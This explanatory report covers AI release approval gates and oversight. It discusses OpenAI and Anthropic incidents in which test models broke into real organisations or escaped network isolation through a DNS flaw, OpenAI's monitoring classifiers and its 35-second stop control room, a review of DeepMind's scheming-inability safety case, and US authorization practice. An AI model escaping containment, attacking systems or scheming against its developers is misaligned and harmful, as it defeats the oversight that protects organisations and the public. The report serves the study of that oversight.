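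Some of the worst incidents of 2026 happened before any release decision. The July break-in at Hugging Face began in one of OpenAI's own tests, while OpenAI was not monitoring the model. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its products at the time, which were stronger than those on the test, would have prevented the break-in.

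Anthropic disclosed a similar problem on 30 July. Its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. Such tests are unusually dangerous if the isolation fails, because testers may switch off a model's safeguards and tell it to attack in order to measure what it can do. If a wrong setting connects the test to the internet, the model may attack real systems.

A test environment is also a configured system, so somebody should clear it before the model runs. For a hacking test, the clearance record could state that the environment has no route to the internet and that an independent team tried to find one and failed. It could also name who watches the logs and who can stop the test. The clearance should lapse if anyone changes the network settings or substitutes a more capable model.

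OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before it is released to the public. In the research stage, models run in isolated environments without live internet access, and OpenAI has its strongest models look for ways to escape. A model must also pass an alignment evaluation before employees can use it. In the later stages, the model can reach more tools and systems, so OpenAI relies more on the model's own behaviour.

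OpenAI has used something like a restricted pilot inside the company too. In July 2026 it disclosed that, after incidents, it had paused internal use of a model designed for long tasks, then restored limited access with added monitoring.

Since the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI has extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as Sol. For Astra, the monitoring covers all use with tools. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. If the system reports a likely breach of a critical boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

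Even these measures did not prevent another escape. On 20 September a model in training used a flaw in the settings of DNS, the internet's address directory, to get around the network isolation and gain limited internet access. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site ITHome, reports that OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI has also built a control room that can stop research models from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order. If staff need half an hour to decide whether to give the order, the decision will account for nearly all of the delay.

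Eight days after this incident, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, these would be safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Aviation and nuclear power use them. OpenAI calls safety cases for AI an aspiration because models behave in new and unexpected ways at each level of capability, which makes it hard to argue as rigorously about their safety.

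### What outsiders found in the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored the frameworks of 12 developers on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

Protocols for deciding whether to proceed were the strongest part of the developers' decision-making. Ten of the 12 developers scored at least 50%, while xAI and Cohere scored 10%. Anthropic, OpenAI, G42, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon each scored 75%, because their frameworks set out who decides and on what basis.

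A developer that scores well on this criterion might still approve a dangerous release. All 12 developers scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and their thresholds often depend on words such as "severe" or "acceptable". A protocol can name the person who decides and still leave that person free to accept almost any result. Stelling and colleagues found that in most cases the chief executive had wide discretion and the board provided too little challenge. Seven developers scored zero for internal audit, and none promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

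The scores measure what companies promise in their frameworks, and a company may act more or less carefully than its framework suggests. The researchers also acknowledge that scoring involves judgment, and part of the comparison is out of date because Anthropic has replaced its policy. The wording still matters because large developers can be fined up to a million dollars in California for violating their own frameworks. This gives them a reason to avoid precise promises, since vague ones are harder to violate.

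*Lessons from External Review* looked closely at a single safety case. Six reviewers from the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, City St George's, University of London, and SaferAI each spent about a day a week on it for three months. Google DeepMind had argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. The argument had two steps:

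1. To cause severe harm, a scheming model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation.
2. Tests showed that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these.

The reviewers praised the case as unusually explicit, but could not tell whether DeepMind had used it in deciding to deploy the model or had written it only as research. This is a serious gap for a clearance, because nobody can say which conclusion would have stopped the deployment, or whether a flaw in the argument should lead DeepMind to reconsider.

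The reviewers also could not tell whether the case covered the model alone or the model with tools and memory. It applied to "internal deployment", which could mean a few research teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees and products such as Search and Android. DeepMind had not defined severe harm either, so the reviewers chose their own definition, which included losses above a billion dollars. OpenAI's threshold is hundreds of billions, so reviewers using different thresholds could disagree about whether the same accident was severe.

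The reviewers challenged the first step of the argument by citing two accidents that required no stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, with estimated losses of at least two billion dollars in the UK alone. In 2012, faulty trading software sent over four million orders in 45 minutes and cost the firm Knight Capital more than 460 million dollars. Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' own limit of a billion dollars, but the CrowdStrike case shows that one bad change with the right access can cause severe harm under ordinary oversight. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* shows only that the published argument did not rule out danger from Gemini 2.5 Pro, not that the model was dangerous.

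### Developers that judge their own evidence

A developer has good reasons to judge its own evidence. It knows the model best, can test unreleased versions, and can stop a training run within minutes. Publishing every detail of a dangerous capability could help attackers. But the developer also chooses the tests, interprets the results and earns money from the release. The review of DeepMind's safety case warns that confirmation bias and conflicting incentives can weaken the arguments developers write about their own models.

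In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, after Anthropic had made a similar pledge. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

- **Apollo Research** examines whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions and whether the safeguards would detect this.
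- **METR** assesses alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- **Transluce** looks for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests.
- **Goodfire** analyses what happens inside models during training.

Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any removals affect its conclusions. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. The blogger thezvi quotes these terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and welcomes the choice of assessors, but argues that their access falls short of Altman's promise.

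Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, makes the same criticism in HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, a repost of an NPR report. She says only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who has not been approved in advance contacts Apollo, its assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which may discourage employees who think the company is ignoring a danger from speaking up.

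OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. The terms are already better than a review of published documents alone, since the assessors can study unreleased models and training data. However, the assessors mostly examine training and internal use, and OpenAI's leadership still makes the release decisions.

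California sued OpenAI in November. According to ITPro, Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and that the company puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. If the case reaches discovery, the state could ask for internal records of release decisions that no outside assessor has seen.

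## Who should decide, and do approval gates make systems more secure?

OpenAI's outside assessors examine its models but don't decide whether to release them. Organisations that clear AI systems for their own use can divide the work similarly. Builders supply the evidence, reviewers test it and give advice, and the authorizing official decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

### Why builders and reviewers should not approve a system

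Carroll explains that under US federal law, contractors may assess a system, but only the government can accept the risk and issue an authorization to operate (ATO). The Department of Defense's chief information officer delegates this authority to the military services and commands, which assign an official to each mission or technology. NIST does not let that official delegate the acceptance of risk further.

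Without this rule, a decision could have no owner. Suppose a company hires a testing firm to examine its mail assistant and launches the assistant because the firm's report is favourable. After a leak, the company blames the firm, and the firm replies that it tested only what the contract specified.

Builders are under pressure to launch. A programme manager's superiors can see whether a system arrives on time but not which breaches were prevented, so security work looks like an expense. Contractors also gain more from visible features than from better controls. The US military places security approval under its chief information officer and purchasing under a different senior official, to keep cost and schedule from overriding security.

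Reviewers shouldn't accept the risk either. They know how often an attack worked, but usually not how much the organisation needs the system. A reviewer who has approved a system also has a reason to play down problems in the next test, because a bad result would make the approval look like a mistake.

Authorizing officials have biases of their own. Carroll points out that federal law makes them answerable for breaches, but they have traditionally faced no penalty for delay. Refusing a system or asking for another document is therefore safer for an official's career. She also finds that officials favour familiar technology. An official might reject a new AI system while an older, less secure program keeps running under its existing approval.

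Congress has tried to correct this with the defence authorization act for 2026, which introduced deadlines, appeals, written reasons for delays, and regular reports to Congress. Carroll thinks it is too early to say whether these rules will change how officials behave.

Dividing the work also makes it easy to blame others for delays. Programme managers blame slow officials, officials blame incomplete files, and contractors blame changing requirements. A company could make one person responsible for getting a decision by an agreed date, without giving that person any say in the decision itself.

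Builders can also undermine the separation by choosing who judges them. The Department of the Air Force has had more than two dozen authorizing officials, with different procedures and paperwork. Carroll describes "authorizing official shopping", in which programmes look for any official who has time for them and have an incentive to pick one who seems to demand less. To prevent this, a company can assign each type of system to an official before anyone applies.

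### The GPT-4 test in India

An approval gate can fail even when everyone's role is clear. In 2022, Microsoft reportedly tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 on users in India before the two companies' joint safety board had approved it. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing*, which summarises a New Yorker investigation, says Microsoft ran the test against OpenAI's advice. Tasha McCauley, a member of OpenAI's board, learned of the test informally after a board meeting in which the chief executive, Sam Altman, had not mentioned it.

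Microsoft's account of its chatbot tests in India has changed. In February 2023, its new Bing chatbot told a New York Times columnist that it loved him and wanted to escape the search engine. Fortune (2023) then reported that users in India appeared to have encountered the chatbot months before its public launch. Microsoft said in a statement, quoted in Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot Sydney*, that it had begun testing a chat feature based on "earlier models" in India in late 2020. Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw told the New York Times that the tests in India did not involve GPT-4. According to Madhyamam, Microsoft confirmed after the New Yorker's investigation that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India. In *OpenAI #16*, Zvi also treats the story as confirmed.

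Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud* reports a similar account from Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee who worked on AI safety. She testified in court in May 2026 that test versions of ChatGPT launched in India through the partnership with Microsoft without initial safety or board approval. She saw this as a sign that OpenAI was not upholding its safety processes. Campbell criticized OpenAI, while the New Yorker's account puts more of the responsibility on Microsoft.

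This suggests that Microsoft could run the model whether or not the board had agreed, though it doesn't show that the test harmed anyone or that the board would have refused permission. A technical gate would be harder to ignore. For example, the servers could block outside users from any model that lacks a digitally signed clearance, and someone outside the product team could hold the signing key. Staff could also check running systems against the list of clearances every day, so that they discover a bypass within a day instead of years later.

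### Delay, paperwork and scarce expertise

Some critics have the opposite complaint, that gates hold up too much. Carroll argues this about the US military, drawing on government documents, academic papers, congressional testimony, news reports and the experiences of authorizing officials, programme managers and contractors. To show how the problems combine, she uses the example of a fictional programme manager who wants to buy an AI-controlled drone swarm.

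She also searched public and internal government repositories for baseline data on approval times, but found none for the whole process or for its individual stages. Existing estimates vary widely, partly because people start counting at different points. Suppose a contractor signs a contract in January, receives clear security requirements in July, submits a complete file the following January, and gets approval in March. The programme manager counts 14 months from the contract, the contractor counts eight from the requirements, and the official counts two from the complete file.

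The available figures show that approval can be slow, but not how long it usually takes. GovCIO Media's *Pentagon Eyes AI Agents to Slash Software Approval Times* quotes Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, as saying that approval can take as long as two years, and that software and AI models would then be outdated before they reached users. Carroll cites a security firm's internal survey of 20 projects, in which approval took up to 36 months. More than half the projects lost time waiting for logins or access to official portals. The sample is small, and the firm sells such assessments.

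Carroll concludes that, for first-time applicants, a disproportionate share of the time passes before anyone tests the system. They have to find an official with the right authority, get access to that official's forms, and work out which controls the official cares about. NIST's catalogue contains over 1,000 controls, and several hundred typically apply to a military system. NIST intends organisations to choose from the catalogue, but many officials have a shorter list of priorities that they rarely write down.

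A long file can also replace a real examination. Some officials are responsible for hundreds of systems with only a handful of staff. They often don't know the technology well, so they judge a programme's credibility by how complete and familiar its documents look. Carroll calls the result "compliance theater". Assessors of cloud systems, for example, routinely ask for physical hardware documents that are irrelevant to the system's design.

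Hiring more assessors would help only if they had the right skills. An assessor needs to understand attacks, the software, the mission and the approval procedure, and few people understand all four. AI systems make the shortage worse because the assessor should also know how a model's training data and design affect its security.

The most serious criticism of approval gates is that they delay repairs. Carroll quotes a former intelligence officer who believed that civilians had died because of software problems while critical fixes waited for approval. This is one person's recollection from a podcast, and Carroll writes only that civilians may have died.

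Delaying a repair can make a system less secure. Suppose attackers have a 2% chance each week of exploiting a known flaw. If the repair waits 26 weeks for approval, the chance of a successful attack before its release is 1 − 0.98^26, or about 41%. If automated tests allow its release after one week, the chance is 2%. The longer review is worthwhile only if it prevents a risk from the repair itself that is greater than the risk added by the delay.

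Delay is less of a security risk when the request is to give a system more power. If the mail assistant has to wait six months for permission to send messages, employees lose some convenience, but the assistant does not become easier to attack. An organisation can therefore have a fast route for repairs and a slower one for new permissions. The fast route needs a way to undo a repair that goes wrong.

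### Ways around a slow gate

The Pentagon is testing AI agents that write the documents needed for an approval, according to GovCIO Media. This could save months if writing is what delays approval. But if officials already rely on files they barely have time to read, producing the files faster will only lengthen the queue. An agent could also describe a control convincingly without checking that it works. It would be more useful to have the agent collect test results directly from the system and a person check a random sample.

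Slow approval may also contribute to leaks by leading employees to use unapproved tools. An employee who has waited five months for the company's assistant might paste a confidential contract into a personal chatbot account, where the company has no logs and no control over the data.

This is plausible, but neither Carroll nor Stanley gives figures for it. Carroll describes other workarounds, such as looking for an official who will approve the system. In her drone example, the programme manager can release an update without review and later argue that the change was not "significant".

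To test whether slow approval drives employees to unapproved tools, a company could cut its approval time from, say, six months to two weeks in half of its departments, and count visits to outside chatbots in both halves before and after the change. This would be better evidence than a survey showing that many employees use unapproved tools. The survey wouldn't show that slow approval was the cause, because some people would prefer their own chatbot anyway.

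### Alternatives to approval at one point in time

Under **continuous authorization**, officials approve the process that produces updates instead of approving each update separately. Kessel Run, a US Air Force software unit, introduced the idea in 2018. Officials authorized its development pipeline, the tools and checks that every update passes through, and its programmers could then release updates that passed the checks. The Pentagon's 2024 criteria for continuous authorization require continuous monitoring of controls, active defence against attacks, and a development process with security built in.

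The main benefit is that updates, especially repairs, go live faster. But nobody reviews each change afresh, so a mistake in the pipeline can affect every update. The pipeline also runs only the tests people have written, which may not cover a new ability such as sending email, so the authorization has to exclude changes of scope.

Continuous authorization does little for new programmes. Carroll notes that nearly every claim of approval within days comes from programmes that had already built their pipelines and had a relationship with an official. Continuous authorization also depends on monitoring, which has been formally required since 2014 but is still one of the least consistently performed parts of the federal procedure.

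Carroll proposes that a system first meet a short list of critical controls. Automated red teaming would then replace much of the remaining checklist. AI agents would attack the system without warning throughout its life, and programme managers would repair the most dangerous weaknesses first. These attacks would produce evidence about the current version of the system, whereas a file describes the system as it was at the time of writing.

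Carroll warns that the agents may miss attacks and that people may trust their reports too much. Carroll adds that the agents need guardrails so that they do not turn against the systems they test. The July break-in at Hugging Face, which began in a test of hacking ability, shows how badly such a test can go. People would still need to check some controls themselves, because an automated attacker is unlikely to discover, for example, that no one has been assigned to answer the alarm at night.

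**Reusing earlier approvals** avoids duplicate work, but it rarely succeeds in the US military. Officials ask for different controls and documents even for similar systems. They often cannot find or open each other's files, and they gain little by trusting a colleague's judgement. Under Carroll's proposal for service-wide approvals, officials would have to justify any exception.

Reusing approvals also spreads mistakes. If one official overlooks a flaw and 20 units rely on the approval, all 20 have a flaw that a second review might have found. Carroll also suggests an AI agent that gathers security assessments from across the government. It would quickly warn units about new weaknesses, but an attacker who broke into it could learn the weaknesses of many systems at once. She would first try it on unclassified, low-impact systems and never use it for nuclear command.

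The most radical alternative is to **replace prior approval with liability**. The Defense Innovation Board, which advised the Pentagon, proposed no longer requiring security compliance before authorization. Suppliers would compete on performance and pay if something went wrong. New companies could enter the market more easily, and soldiers would get new software sooner.

Carroll objects that a payment cannot undo the loss of military secrets or of lives. The threat of having to pay may not deter carelessness either, because someone has to detect the breach, trace it to the supplier and collect the money, and a start-up with two million dollars cannot pay for fifty million dollars of damage. For a tool that summarises public documents, liability might be enough, because a failure would do little damage and be easy to fix.

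Carroll would keep an initial security requirement and fix later problems after release, provided the software is easy to update. This seems a reasonable compromise for ordinary flaws, but it works less well for AI systems with access to confidential data.

### Outside reviewers and audit laws

An organisation that lacks reviewers, or doubts their independence, can bring in outside reviewers. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) discusses licensed bodies that would check whether an AI system meets stated criteria. All four authors belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, so they have an interest in the field's growth, but much of the paper covers what could go wrong.

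As in R-BED, each finding would apply only to a stated version, use and setting, and the reviewer would plan the tests in advance. An outside review may be necessary only for some uses, for example screening job applicants but not drafting emails. "Insufficient evidence" should be a valid result, so that a company can't improve its report by withholding information.

Missing information has already hindered public audits. When Michigan's state auditor examined an algorithm used by the unemployment insurance agency, the agency failed to provide complete, credible and timely data, which it depended on its outside developer to supply. A company that rents a model could have the same problem, because the developer holds most of the information about training and safeguards. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want the law to require developers to share such information with reviewers of deployed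 systems.

Evaluators can find it difficult to be independent even with full access. Developers often pay for their own evaluations or choose whom to invite. The pool of qualified evaluators is small, and many have social and professional ties to the developers' staff. If both groups share the same ideas about risk, they could overlook the same problem. Kalkar and colleagues compare this with forensic science, where expertise and good intentions have not prevented bias. They suggest testing evaluators' skills independently, as forensic laboratories do.

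Several US states have passed laws on outside reviewers. The following table is based on the summary by Kalkar and colleagues.

| Law | What it does | Must developers have a review? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (July 2026) | Requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, covering catastrophic risks | Yes |
| California SB 813 (September 2026) | Lets qualified organisations earn an official designation as verifiers | No |
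| California AB 1405 (September 2026) | Requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029 | No |
| Connecticut HB 5222 (May 2026) | Starts a pilot with up to five verifiers; companies that pass can use the result as evidence in civil cases | No |

Illinois requires auditors to be competent and financially independent of the developers, but Kalkar and colleagues list no authority that decides who qualifies. An annual audit also isn't a gate, because a developer that releases a new model every two months will release most of its models between audits. The prospect of being caught may make the developer more careful, but by the time an audit reveals that it ignored its own procedure, the model may have been in use for months. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bill in Congress, would shorten the gap by requiring assessments every six months.

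These audits will be of little help to a company that wants to clear a document assistant, because the Illinois law concerns model-level catastrophic risks. Kalkar and colleagues argue that verification bodies should serve such companies too.

### What evidence would show that gates work?

Much of the evidence concerns delays or individual failures. Finding out whether gates reduce breaches would require researchers to compare otherwise similar organisations or systems with and without gates. Carroll's brief contains no such comparison, and there was no baseline even for approval times, so it cannot settle the question. The GPT-4 test in India shows that a company can bypass a gate. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a gate can stop a release, but nobody knows what damage that release would have caused.

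Simple comparisons of breach counts can mislead. Organisations tend to review their most dangerous systems most thoroughly, so reviewed systems may suffer more breaches than others even if every review helps. A gate can also make staff better at noticing breaches. Suppose a company has 20 breaches in a year and detects five. It then introduces a gate that requires better logs, and the next year it has ten breaches and detects eight. Recorded breaches have risen from five to eight, even though the actual number has halved.

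Srivastava lists seven hypotheses about his own method, R-BED, and reports that none of the studies he proposes has taken place. The hypotheses are also a useful guide to what researchers would need to measure about approval gates in general. The right-hand column gives one possible way to test each.

| Untested hypothesis | Possible test |
|---|---|
| Trained reviewers agree on the status of evidence and on which consequences are severe more often than chance would produce | Several reviewers judge the same records separately |
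| Reconstructing past incidents with the method reveals the gap that investigators later reported more often than an unstructured review does | Two groups receive only the information available before the incident |
| Independent testers find failures that a system's own team misses | Both test the same system without seeing each other's results |
| Measured effects of a control predict how well it contains failures later | Researchers compare test results with incidents in operation |
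| Teams can complete the record at an acceptable cost, and doing so changes at least one decision or safeguard | Teams log their hours and every change they make |
| The rules block decisions that experts consider unsupported, without blocking many that they consider supported | Experts judge past decisions without knowing what the rules would say |
| Monitoring the most serious consequences first avoids more harm than spreading the same budget evenly or by frequency | Similar departments use different plans with equal budgets |

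Even if all seven hypotheses were correct, gates might not reduce breaches. A review could be consistent, affordable and good at finding faults, yet delay so many repairs that the organisation is no safer overall. Researchers would also have to count the harm these delays cause.

An experiment could assign low-risk systems at random to either a full review or a short checklist, with the same monitoring for both groups. But breaches are rare, so the experiment would need more AI systems than most organisations have. If the full review cut the share of systems breached each year from 2% to 1%, researchers would need about 2,300 systems in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

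Planted attacks would give an answer sooner. If the full review cut the share of systems that a red team can break into from 40% to 20%, about 80 systems in each group would be enough to detect the difference. The result would apply only to attacks like the red team's. Withholding a review from half of the high-consequence systems would be hard to defend, so for those systems researchers would have to compare two kinds of full review.

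Organisations can collect some of this information without an experiment by recording, for each application, when every stage began and ended, what the reviewers found, what the team changed as a result, and which incidents followed. Carroll's search would have found more if the government had kept such records. If a company's reviewers have not changed a system or stopped a launch in two years, its builders may be unusually careful, or the reviewers may be checking only the paperwork. The company could find out by submitting a harmless test system with a known flaw and seeing whether the reviewers catch it.
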